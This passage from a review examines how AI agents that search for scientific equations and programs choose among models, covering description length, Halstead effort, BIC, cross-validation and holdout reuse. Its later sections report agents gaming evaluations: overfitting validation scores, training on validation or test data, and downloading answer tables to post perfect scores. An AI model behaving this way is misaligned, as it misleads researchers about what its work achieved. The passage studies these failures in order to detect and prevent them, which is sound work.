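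Current surveys have noise of roughly 40% to 60%. At those levels, the top-ranked formula was a simpler one with one parameter, $\theta_0/(r^2(r+1))$, although the simulated clusters followed the NFW formula. The two formulas match far from the centre, where measurements are most precise, and differ near the centre, where measurements are poor. The NFW formula stayed in the top ten throughout. An astronomer who got the same ranking from real data would therefore have no good reason to reject the NFW formula, and would do better to look for measurements closer to the centre.

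### A language model proposes and a separate score selects

*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) describes SYMLANG, a system in which a language model proposes equations but does not rank them, as Xie and colleagues recommend. A set of rules first excludes formulas that break physical constraints, such as those that add a length to a time. This removes 71.3% of the possible formulas on average. A language model with 7 billion parameters then proposes 2,000 equations from a short summary of the data. A numerical optimizer fits the constants, and the system ranks the results by description length.

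Baig and Gillani tested SYMLANG on 133 simulated systems, including pendulums, circuits and epidemics. With 10% noise, it recovered the exact form of the equation in 83.7% of cases, compared with 61.3% for PySR. They then changed one part at a time. Selecting by likelihood alone, without the description length, lowered recovery to 69.1%. This was a slightly larger drop than when they replaced the language model with random proposals that obeyed the same rules, which lowered recovery to 72.4%. Removing the rules lowered it to 66.2%.

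The overall recovery rate may be too optimistic because the language model may have seen some of the test equations during training. It trained on equations from the Feynman benchmark, a standard collection of physics formulas, and from BioModels, a database of biological models. Some of the test systems came from the same two sources. The comparison between selectors is more trustworthy because both versions used the same proposer.

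SYMLANG's score is also a looser version of description length. It adds about 16 nats for every constant, however precisely the data determine its value, and it multiplies the code length by a weight chosen to predict well on held-out data. The trade-off between fit and simplicity is therefore another tuned quantity.

### The choice of language

A formula's code length depends on the symbols available. Desmond gives the example of $\tan(x)$, which has two nodes and two symbols and takes 1.4 nats if there is a symbol for tangent. Otherwise it has to be written as $\sin(x)/\cos(x)$, which has five nodes and four symbols and takes 6.9 nats. The choice of symbols alone makes the same function 256 times as probable before any data are considered. An agent that can add symbols during the search could define one for a pattern it has just found in the noise, making a long formula look short.

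The code also assigns the same length to formulas that have the same number of nodes and use the same symbols. For example, $\sin(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$ and $\sin(\sin(x_1 + x_2))$ both have five nodes and the same symbols, though a physicist would expect the first far more often.

These choices have changed which formula wins in real problems. Bartlett and colleagues used 1,590 supernovae to search for the formula that relates the expansion rate of the universe to redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The winner for the squared expansion rate was $\theta_0 x^x$, where $x$ is one plus the redshift, although very few scientific laws contain $x^x$. Its description length was 4.9 nats shorter than that of the standard cosmological equation, which makes it 136 times as probable under this code.

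A follow-up, *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023), replaced the structural term with a prior learned from 161 known scientific equations. The prior favors combinations of operations that often occur together in those equations. With it, the $x^x$ formulas dropped out of the top four, and the standard equation rose from 37th place to fourth. Desmond reports a similar change in a search for the energy curve behind inflation, a brief burst of rapid expansion in the early universe. The first winner was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\phi))))$. With a prior learned from published theories of inflation, more conventional formulas won, a different one for each of the two sets of symbols tried.

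A learned prior has its own bias. In the 2023 benchmarks, it did worse than the plain structural code at recovering $\sqrt{x}$, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations. The prior would also penalize a new law that looks unlike the training equations.

The prior on the parameters matters too. If all values of a parameter were equally probable, the averaged likelihood would be useless for comparing models. One solution, the fractional Bayes factor, uses a small share of the information in the data to set the prior and the rest to compare the models. The version that Bartlett and colleagues use penalizes each parameter half as much as BIC does. Before any penalty for structure, B would lead A by 0.6 nats with this method, whereas A leads by 4.4 under BIC.

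Defenders of description length reply that every selection rule involves a choice about which formulas to favor, and that description length at least makes this choice visible. Even leaving out the prior favors long formulas. Someone who objects to a code can change it and see how the selection changes.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. The prior is fixed, while the evidence from the fit grows with each measurement. The 5.5 nats that a tangent symbol saves equal 11 points of misfit. A real effect the size of B's would offset that with about 1,200 more measurements.

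This reply is weaker when the rival equations predict almost the same thing. Over the range of the supernova data, $x^x$ and the standard equation give nearly identical curves, so adding more supernovae at the same distances would distinguish them slowly. Measurements at greater distances would distinguish them better.

A scientist can limit the problem by fixing the symbols and the prior before the agent sees the data, and by checking whether the same model wins under other reasonable codes, as it does for models A and B. If each node had to name one of ten available symbols, even when the formula used fewer, B's structure would take 27.6 nats more to encode than A's. If B were a fourth-degree polynomial in its most compact form, it would need only A's four symbols, and its structure would take 16.6 nats more. A wins in both cases because B's fit is better by only 6 nats. In a field where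 terms like B's appear in most known laws, a learned prior could reverse this result.

Changing the prior does not help if no candidate is right. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that the usual interpretation of these scores, as evidence about which model is true, fits best when the true process is among the candidates. When every candidate is misspecified, the ranking still shows which one compresses the data best, and Bartlett and colleagues regard that as the purpose of MDL. But the accompanying probabilities only compare the candidates with one another.

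Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a result that, for a given amount of data, there is a noise level above which no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, many different formulas have almost the same description length. To handle this, SYMLANG refits its best candidates to 200 resampled versions of the data and reports a weighted list when the top-ranked formula keeps changing. In tests where half of the variables were hidden, it correctly flagged 91.3% of the systems whose equations the data could not determine.

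## Measuring complexity when the theory is a program

Description length suits formulas, which are short strings of symbols from a fixed list. Many theories need more than one formula. For example, a theory of how people learn from rewards has to specify what they remember, how each outcome changes that memory and how the memory shapes their next choice. A short computer program can specify all three. Cognitive science is the clearest case of agents fitting flexible models to large datasets, because one experiment can record more than 100,000 choices and language models write code easily.

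### Searching for a program

In these studies, a theory is a function that runs once for every choice. It takes the last choice, the reward that followed and a list of stored numbers called the state. It returns an updated state and a probability for each option in the next choice. The simplest version stores one value per option. After every reward, it moves the value of the chosen option part of the way towards that reward, and it gives higher probabilities to options with higher values. A free parameter called the learning rate sets how far the value moves.

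*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev et al., 2025) used a language model to search for such functions and found programs that outperformed the leading hand-built models for three species. Later studies use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that runs much the same loop as LLM-SR. A language model rewrites a few lines of a parent program, an optimizer fits the new version's parameters to the recorded choices, and programs that predict better are more likely to become parents.

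### Rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to compare how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in games of up to 300 rounds against 15 computer opponents. Some opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the player's previous move. Others tracked the player's habits and countered them. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120b each play 20 games against every opponent, for 90,000 choices per model.

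For each of the five datasets, the search used half of the games, and the resulting programs were evaluated on the other half with two-fold cross-validation. The evaluation games were split into two groups, and parameters fitted on one group were used to predict the choices in the other, then the groups were swapped. The score is the normalized likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the moves players actually made. Random guessing scores 1/3.

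The programs beat random guessing and a learning model from behavioural game theory on every dataset. They were also compared with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The programs matched the network on the choices of people and gpt-oss-120b, and beat it on the other three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was more prone to overfitting.

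The search also produced many programs with similarly high scores, and BIC could not choose between them. BIC adds a penalty for each free parameter, but every program received a list of ten parameters and the same data. On 129,087 choices, BIC would add 10 × ln 129,087, or about 118 points, to each program's misfit, so it would rank them by fit alone. Yet the programs differ greatly in how many numbers they store from round to round. The one that Wang and colleagues chose for gpt-oss-120b stores 10, the one for people stores 33, and the one for GPT-5.1 stores 57.

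### Halstead effort

Wang and colleagues therefore measured the code itself, using Halstead effort, a rule of thumb from software engineering for how much work it takes to understand a program. It divides code into operators, such as + and =, and operands, the names and numbers they act on. If a program has $\eta_1$ distinct operators and $\eta_2$ distinct operands, which appear $N_1$ and $N_2$ times in total, then

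$$V = (N_1+N_2)\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2) \qquad D = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2} \qquad E = D \times V$$

The volume $V$ is like the structural term in an equation's description length, but measured in bits instead of nats. The difficulty $D$ rises when the code uses more kinds of operators or keeps reusing the same names. The effort $E$ is the product of $V$ and $D$.

Suppose model A is the line of code `y = a + b*x`, and model B is a fourth-degree polynomial in compact form, `y = a + x*(b + x*(c + x*(d + x*e)))`. If brackets do not count, the figures are:

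| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct operators, distinct operands | 3, 4 | 3, 7 |
| Total operators, total operands | 3, 4 | 9, 10 |
| Volume | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| Difficulty | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Effort | 29 | 135 |

B takes 4.6 times as much effort as A and reduces the misfit by 12 points. The definition of effort does not determine whether the better fit justifies the extra effort, because effort, unlike description length, does not share a unit with the misfit. A selector that uses effort therefore has to treat fit and simplicity as separate goals.

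### Choosing a program from the frontier

AlphaEvolve can pursue both goals at once and return a Pareto frontier of programs. Wang and colleagues picked a theory from the frontier by keeping the programs that scored within 0.005 of the best on the evaluation games, then taking the one with the lowest effort.

By construction, this choice lowers normalized likelihood by less than 0.005. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so the best one scored less than 0.496 and gave a typical move a probability at most about 1% higher. Over the roughly 45,000 evaluation choices, that 1% could add up to $2 \times 45{,}000 \times \ln(0.496/0.491)$, or about 910 points of misfit. Both programs have ten parameters, so any criterion that measures complexity by counting parameters would prefer the best-scoring one.

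These points would come from predicting choices that the parameters had not been fitted to, so most of them would reflect real patterns in play. The reason to prefer the simpler program is therefore parsimony by components, meaning fewer mechanisms to understand, rather than protection against overfitting. Description length could put program length and predictive loss on the same scale. Naming a symbol from a vocabulary of 100 takes 4.6 nats, so a loss of 455 nats (half of 910 points) would be offset by a program about 100 symbols shorter, perhaps ten lines of code. The tolerance of 0.005 has no such justification, and a different tolerance could select a different theory.

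All five chosen programs learn the values of moves from past rewards and keep a record of the opponent's moves to predict the next one. The program for people keeps three numbers, which track how often the opponent has recently played rock, paper and scissors. The two Gemini programs keep nine, which track how often each move follows each other move. GPT-5.1's program keeps 27 because it uses the previous two moves. These three language models also won more often than people did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their larger records.

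The selection rule could have favored a program that omits a weak but real human tendency to notice sequences. Wang and colleagues have some evidence against this, because the programs found for language models predicted people's choices worse than the human program did, even after refitting. But those programs differ from the human one in several ways, so their worse predictions can't be attributed to the size of the record alone. Giving the human program a nine-number record and refitting it would be a more direct test.

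They also checked whether the main ideas appeared only in the chosen programs. A language model listed the ideas in every program on the frontiers for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of the programs included learning from rewards, and most of those that fit well included a model of the opponent. If a mechanism recurs along the frontier, finding it depends less on the exact tolerance used to choose a program.

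Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, pursued fit first and simplicity second. They used five datasets in which people, rats, flies or monkeys chose between options for rewards. The programs with the best fit predicted about as well as neural networks, but had 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the hand-built models. A second search then shortened them, while requiring each program to keep a set share of its gain in fit over the hand-built model:

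| Share of the gain to keep | Effort relative to the best-fitting program | Readability, as Kasenberg and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

The shortest programs had about 59% of the effort of the hand-built models, and 54 of the 58 programs evaluated still fit significantly better than those models. Much of the extra code in the best-fitting programs was therefore not needed to beat the existing theories. Choosing a program that a scientist could read easily meant giving up half of the gain in fit.

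### Selecting by BIC

BIC can rank programs with different numbers of parameters. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish et al., 2025) describes GeCCo, which prompts a language model with the task instructions, some participants' data and a template function to generate candidate models. GeCCo scores these by BIC and feeds the results back to the language model. The generated models performed as well as or better than the best published models in decision making, learning, planning and working memory.

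*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) also selects models by BIC. Its system, DisCo, fits each person's parameters on the first half of their choices and computes BIC on the second half. In the learning task, the second half is 45 of each person's 90 choices, so each parameter adds about ln 45, or 3.8 points, to the BIC. A useless parameter already tends to worsen predictions on choices it was not fitted to, so this score penalizes it twice. That is strict, but it suits researchers who want every parameter to describe a trait of the person.

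DisCo also uses a component called the Cleaner to check a program's parameters for two problems. The fitted values of two parameters may rise and fall together across people, in which case neither can be interpreted as a separate trait. A parameter may also be almost the same for everyone, so it cannot explain differences between people. When the Cleaner finds either problem, it asks the language model to simplify the program and accepts the simpler version if its BIC is comparable.

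A second component, the Validator, checks that a program's predictions are valid. It rejects programs that give different answers to identical inputs or read the choice they are supposed to predict. It also scrambles later data and checks that earlier predictions stay the same. It bans negative list positions because position −1 in Python is the last item, which would let the first prediction depend on the final trial.

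BIC cannot replace these checks. In a planning task, Kwon and colleagues started searches from a simple published model, with and without the two components. Removing both lowered the average BIC from 221 to 158, apparently a great improvement, but 17.8% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent answers and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict as an input. Results also varied far more between runs. When the searches started from a richer model, removing both components made little difference to the average BIC, though invalid programs were still accepted. Removing the prompt's instruction to keep models simple raised the average only from 221 to 225, within the usual variation between runs.

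Kwon and colleagues also ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, with the same starting models and budget of 200 candidates per run. DisCo's final model was valid in every run, while GeCCo's was valid in three of five runs on each task. GeCCo lets the language model edit the code that computes the likelihood, so a mistake there, such as probabilities that do not add up to one, can produce a false score. In DisCo, the language model writes only the predictions, and fixed code scores them.

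The average BIC of the valid models on new participants was:

| Task | Hand-built model | DisCo | GeCCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 231.7 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 837.9 |

The memory task asked people whether they had seen a word before, and the second half of each person's data had about 50 answers. A model that gave every answer a probability of one half would score about 69, so GeCCo's models did far worse than chance. They must have given almost no probability to some of the answers people gave. Kwon and colleagues point out that DisCo split each person's data during its search in the same way as in this final test, while GeCCo fitted all the data at once. The test therefore favored DisCo on fit, but not on validity.

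### Short code and real mechanisms

Halstead effort depends on how a program is written as well as on what it does. If model B's polynomial is written with each power of $x$ as a repeated multiplication, its effort rises from 135 to 353, although its predictions stay the same. Searches can usefully shorten such code, but code can also become shorter by moving its complexity elsewhere. For example, the `polyval` function in the Python library NumPy evaluates any polynomial. With the function's name counted as an operator, `y = polyval(p, x)` has an effort of about 12, less than half that of the straight line, although `p` holds all five of B's coefficients.

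Real theories rely on libraries in the same way. Some of the models that Prystawski and colleagues discovered are written in memo, a language for describing people who reason about one another's reasoning. A few lines of memo can specify a long chain of such reasoning, so comparing their length with that of an ordinary Python program would reveal little about which theory is simpler. A fair comparison would either fix the permitted libraries before the search or count the library code that each program uses.

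Low effort also doesn't guarantee that code is easy to follow, because the measure doesn't account for comments, layout or consistency. Kasenberg and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite their shortened programs for readability, and accepted a rewrite only if it gave the same outputs on 100 random test sequences. Rewrites of 41 of the 43 programs passed this test.

People can misinterpret even a readable program. In the experiment where people chose among four options, Kasenberg and colleagues at first thought that the programs gradually adjusted the value of a chosen option. When they deleted or simplified parts of the code one at a time, they found that a simpler rule, in which each new reward completely replaces the old value, was enough for the predictions.

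The rock-paper-scissors program for people recognizes a win by checking whether the reward equals exactly 0.3, the scaled value of the three points for winning, and a loss by checking for −0.1. If the experimenters multiplied all the points by ten, the program as written would treat every win and loss as a tie, while people would surely still know when they had won. Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses about behaviour and do not claim that the programs describe the true mechanism.

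Several mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied people's wrong answers to puzzles about inferring a rule for transforming coloured grids. A language model edited a correct program for each puzzle to try to reproduce a person's wrong answer exactly. It succeeded for about half of the wrong answers, finding a median of two distinct programs for each answer it reproduced.

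On puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, which suggests that people had inferred simpler rules. But the editing method could only shorten a program or leave its length unchanged, so LeGris and colleagues repeated it with correct answers as the target. Those programs came out 5.2% shorter, which leaves only 13.9 percentage points that people's errors could explain. Any study that uses code length as evidence about minds needs a similar control, because a language model told to simplify will produce simple programs whether or not the mind uses simple rules.

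New predictions can help separate a real mechanism from a convenient description. Some of Kasenberg and colleagues' programs for the four-option experiment included an unusual rule that a person's habit of repeating an option disappears after a single different choice. The rule implies that, beyond a certain length, a longer run of the same choice makes a return to it less likely, while standard models predict the opposite. In the data, the chance of returning rose for runs of up to five choices and then fell. The pattern came from the same experiment used to develop the programs, so it supports this interpretation of the code more than it tests the theory.

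Brain recordings could provide a more independent test. Jagadish and colleagues propose requiring a program to predict neural activity as well as choices, since its stored variables, such as the value of an option, should correspond to something measurable in the brain. Kasenberg and colleagues' programs for modeling monkeys' choices could be tested this way, because they track the novelty of an image separately from its expected reward, while most earlier models combined the two in one value. If the programs are right, the two quantities should correspond to distinct brain activity, and disrupting one should change the monkeys' choices differently from disrupting the other.

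## Testing on data the search has not used

The right complexity penalty is hard to set for an agent that invents candidate models as it searches. A scientist can avoid this problem by setting some data aside and checking each model's predictions against them. This does not require counting parameters or symbols, so it works for a formula, a program or a neural network. But the data set aside become a less reliable test as the agent consults them, and they share many of the flaws of the dataset they came from.

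### Training data, validation data and a sealed holdout

The data are usually split into three sets. The agent fits each candidate's parameters to the training data. It then compares the candidates on the validation data, which it does not use for fitting but may consult many times. Neither the agent nor the search ever has access to the third set, the holdout. The scientist uses it once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen model predicts.

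Suppose the scientist collects 1,000 new measurements, keeps them hidden from the search, and computes the misfits of models A and B on them without refitting any parameters. If B's effect is real, B's misfit should be about 6 points lower than A's, as AIC predicts. If noise produced all 12 points of B's original gain, B's misfit should be about 12 points higher than A's. Chance shifts either result by about 7 points (one standard deviation), so the test would usually distinguish the two cases.

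Taking the holdout from the existing data gives a much weaker test. With 800 measurements for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the holdout, a real B would lead A on the holdout by only about 0.5 points, with a chance variation of about 2.3 points. It would beat A in about 59% of such tests, and a B that had fitted only noise would still beat A in about 29%. If B is fitted to the original 1,000 measurements, the holdout needs about 5,300 measurements for B's expected lead to reach twice the chance variation.

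### Cross-validation in practice

Cross-validation uses every measurement for both fitting and testing. In the five-fold version, the agent divides the 1,000 measurements into five groups of 200 and fits each model five times, leaving out a different group each time for testing. Leaving out one measurement at a time would require 1,000 fits per model.

An agent that writes its own cross-validation code can easily mistakenly choose a term before it splits the data. Suppose it tries 1,000 useless terms on all the data, keeps the best one, and then cross-validates only that term's coefficient. The term typically gains 11.5 points by fitting noise, and cross-validation would still show a gain of about 9, because the agent used all five groups to choose it. To avoid this, the agent has to repeat the whole search five times, leaving out a different group each time. The five searches may return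 different formulas, so the score measures how well the search works, not how good any one formula is.

Even a correctly computed cross-validation score is noisy, and an agent that keeps minimizing it will start to fit the noise. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites work by Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot, which found that this kind of overfitting can be as large as the differences between competing learning methods.

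*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of AI agents that operate computers, provides an extreme case. Its developers wanted a method for choosing 32 of 107 tasks so that a new model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and let it devise methods. Cross-validation fitted each method to five models and measured its error on the sixth, with each model left out in turn. Over 34 methods, the agent cut this error from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The developers had withheld a seventh model's results, and the error on that model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A single withheld model gives only a rough estimate of the true error, but it is enough to show that the 0.01 did not reflect the method's accuracy on new models.

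### How validation data wear out

Suppose an agent has built 200 models like B, each with three useless parameters that gained 12 points on the training data by chance, and compares each with A on 1,000 validation measurements. On average they lose by 12 points, and each has only about a 0.5% chance of leading by the 6 points expected of a real B. But if their errors are unrelated, the best of the 200 would typically lead by about 7. A lead of that size would be good evidence for a single candidate, but luck alone would produce it after 200 comparisons.

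The problem gets worse when the agent uses the scores to design its next candidates, because it can then overfit validation data that it never sees. For example, an agent could submit 200 sets of random guesses for 5,000 yes-or-no cases and read the accuracy of each set. If it reversed every set that scored below 50% and then took a majority vote of all 200 on each case, the combined guesses would score about 56% on the validation data and 50% on new cases. An agent that combines pieces of high-scoring candidates unintentionally does a milder version of this. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) notes that a holdout becomes part of the search when researchers repeatedly consult it and revise their method each time.

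*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which reusing data can mislead a search. Picking the best of several candidates in one round favors the luckiest. Testing over many rounds gives candidates more opportunities to score well by chance. When an agent designs candidates from earlier scores, they are no longer independent of the data used to test them. Standard corrections for the number of tests address the first two problems, but they assume that the candidates are independent of the test data.

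To measure the harm from reusing evaluation data, Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that classifies types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes. The search compared them on the same 2,000 cases every time and kept changes that scored well. The researchers ran each of five search methods, modelled on current self-improving systems, 30 times, and checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate cases. Depending on the method, 18% to 21% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on the separate cases. With 10,000 evaluation cases instead of 2,000, the range was 8% to 17%.

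These false changes did little harm to accuracy. The simplest method, which kept the best-scoring candidate in each round, improved accuracy by 7.04 percentage points, as good a result as any other method's. Someone who wants only a good classifier might accept the false changes, but each accepted change in a scientific theory is a claim about the world, and it would be serious if a fifth of them were wrong.

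### Evaluation noise or memorisation

Validation scores can mislead for reasons other than overuse. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied agents that enter past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. These agents write a program, score it on validation data, revise it and submit the version with the best score. If they had instead submitted the version with the best score on the competition's hidden test data, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Real competitors cannot choose that way, and part of the difference is luck on the test data, but the agents had still often chosen the wrong version by relying on validation scores.

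In *AIRA2*, a study led by Meta, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations for why candidates that score well during a search can do worse on new data. One is memorisation, in which a long search fits the particular cases in the validation data. The other is evaluation noise, in which the scores are unreliable and the search keeps candidates whose scores are too high by chance. In earlier systems, each candidate program set its own validation split and output its own score.

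If the agent scored model A on one set of 1,000 measurements and model B on another, chance would shift the difference between their misfits by about 63 points, compared with about 7 if it scored both on the same set.

Bugs add errors too. One agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Its program stored the outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for numbers, and the function returned an error of 0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would have kept the program as its best candidate indefinitely.

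Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent, AIRA2, splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every candidate. The agent can train on 80% of the data. A separate program scores each candidate on another 10%, whose correct answers the agent never sees, and returns only the score. The last 10% is used only after the search ends, to choose which candidate to submit. The competition's own test data then serve as the sealed holdout.

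They ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 competitions, with and without this protocol. Without it, the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. The average position on the competition leaderboard, where 100 is the top, was:

| Hours of search | Fixed split, hidden answers | Own splits, self-reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 |
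| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. With self-reported scores, the agent did not improve over two more days of search, but with the protocol it kept improving.

To separate memorisation from noise, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final submission in two ways, using either the 10% of the data that had guided the search or another 10% that the search had not used. If the agent had memorised the first set, choosing by it should have produced worse submissions as the search went on. The two methods gave almost the same results, and performance on the test data kept rising with both. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 points. They conclude that noise, not memorisation, caused the decline reported in earlier work.

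The comparison is good evidence against memorisation within 72 hours on tasks of this kind. It does not show which part of the protocol helped most, because the version without it lost the fixed split, the hidden answers and the outside scoring together. An agent can also consult the validation data less often when its programs take hours to train. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a figure of roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day for a single-GPU agent on heavy tasks, while an agent fitting formulas can score thousands. They warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

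### Limiting what the agent can learn from a score

Other evidence suggests that reuse often does less harm than theory allows. Bertran and colleagues describe a 2019 study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which compared the public rankings available during each competition with the final rankings on separate data and found little substantial overfitting. Bertran and colleagues explain that successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at a benchmark hundreds of times, but the resulting strategy is usually a brief list of familiar choices, which cannot hold much information about particular validation cases.

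This idea has a precise form. For one model fixed in advance, the average error on $n$ validation cases is probably close to its true error. Now suppose the validation data can influence the final model only by selecting one of $M$ messages, from a list fixed before anyone saw those data. At most $M$ different models can result, so multiplying the chance of a misleading score by $M$ covers all of them. If each case scores between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the validation error of every one of the $M$ models lies within

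$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. The term $\ln M$ is the length of the message in nats, as in the description length of a formula. With 5,000 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for a single model and 3.3 points for the best of 1,000 that an agent listed in advance.

Exact scores reveal far more. Accuracy on 5,000 cases can take 5,001 values, so 50 exact scores have $5{,}001^{50}$ possible combinations, and the margin would be about 21 points. Bertran and colleagues therefore tested a one-bit ladder, in which the agent learns after each query only whether its new model beat the best one so far. They limited the agent in advance to 50 queries and 7 improvements.

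The first model always counts as an improvement, so that result reveals nothing. With 5,000 cases, its margin is 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 for a single test, because the seven improvements share the 5% chance of error. The model at the seventh improvement depends on which 6 of the other 49 queries counted as improvements. About 14 million combinations are possible, so its margin grows to 4.7 points. All seven margins hold at once with at least 95% probability, however the agent uses the answers.

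The experimenters used Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting income from census data. On all eight, agents on the ladder matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores when tested on separate data. On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the formula gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points. Some margins were narrow enough to confirm that a later model was better than an earlier one.

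A test with margins of this size can confirm large improvements, but the margins would be far too wide to confirm an effect like the one in model B, which changes the typical prediction error by 0.6%.

Sun and colleagues compare each candidate with the current system on the same cases, which cancels much of the noise. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any. It divides a total error allowance of, say, 5% among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred, so the evidence it requires rises steeply as the search continues. In round 200, after three accepted changes and with eight candidates per round, each comparison gets an error allowance of about 1 in $10^{17}$.

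In the forest-cover experiment, REUSE accepted no false changes in 60 runs. With 2,000 cases, it made 3.2 changes per run, compared with 13.0 for the simplest method. The final improvement was nearly the same, at 7.02 points for REUSE and 7.04 for the simplest method. Fewer changes can produce nearly the same improvement when a few large ones account for most of the progress. If every real effect were small, the same rule would reject most of them.

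### The reproducer test

Bertran and colleagues also tested directly whether an agent's results fit into a short message. An explorer agent searched with full scores. A second agent read the record of the search and described the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only this description, the training data and some starter code, and could not see the validation data or the explorer's code. For an image task, a complete 63-token description listed the layers of a small neural network and a few training settings.

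They applied this to 41 checkpoints, each a point where an explorer had reached a new best score. In 38 of them, the reproducer's validation score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. The three failures were on two image tasks. Reproducers given an empty description only matched the explorers' first attempts, so the descriptions did contain information needed for the later gains.

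An explorer should fail the test when its gains come from the validation data. To check this, the experimenters gave explorers direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers soon trained their models on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions fell short of the explorer at all 38. They also fell short at some of the other 64, giving 6 false alarms.

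That result concerns blatant cheating, but a hypothesis generator is more likely to overfit by luck. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 useless terms and keeps the one with the best validation score. It can name that term in a few tokens, and the reproducer would then fit the same term to the same training data and get the same lucky score. A successful reproduction therefore doesn't rule out luck, although the formula above allows for it by widening the margin when the agent chooses among 1,000 terms.

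The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the experimental findings. Bertran and colleagues proved that the ladder's margins hold for the explorer's own models. The proof assumes that the validation cases are independent samples of the same population as future cases, that the experimenters fix the limits beforehand, and that the agent learns about the validation data only through the ladder. The proof for the reproducer test covers only the reproducer's model, and its margin is wide. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message and 5,000 cases, the margin is nearly 20 points. The evidence that explorers' strategies are usually short and that ordinary searches overfit little comes from experiments on eight tasks with one kind of agent.

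### What a random split cannot test

A random split gives a holdout that differs from the training data only in its noise. If all 1,000 measurements come from the same range of temperatures, so does the holdout, and a model that fails at higher temperatures can still pass the test.

Any bias that affects the whole dataset also affects both parts. In the earlier example, a million measurements came from 1,000 sessions, each with its own small calibration error. Suppose an agent uses a random half of the measurements to fit a useless parameter that varies from session to session. The parameter would still appear to gain about 19 points on average on the other half, because both halves contain the same sessions with the same calibration errors. If the scientist instead put each session entirely in one half, the parameter would lose about 41 points, which would show that it is useless. Splitting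 by session would not reveal an error that affects every session in the same way, such as a fault in the only instrument.

The holdout may also have been in the language model's training data. If a dataset and its accepted law are in textbooks, an agent can propose the law from memory, and a holdout taken from that dataset tests the model's recall. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorised validation data would bypass both the ladder and the short message. They give two reasons to doubt that this happened, though they do not consider the question settled. The explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best models, and the reproducers did worse when the message was very short.

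An agent with internet access can also download the answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 20 machine-learning research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. They read the code behind all 11 and found problems in 5. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table of the correct answers, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. In another task, it trained on public examples that turned out to be the test set. In a third, it used a ready-made code-writing model that had probably seen the test problems in its own training. Most of the other six results came from tasks where the agent trained its models from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules. Cutting off internet access would prevent the downloads, but it can't remove what a language model has already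 learned.

### Tests by extrapolation

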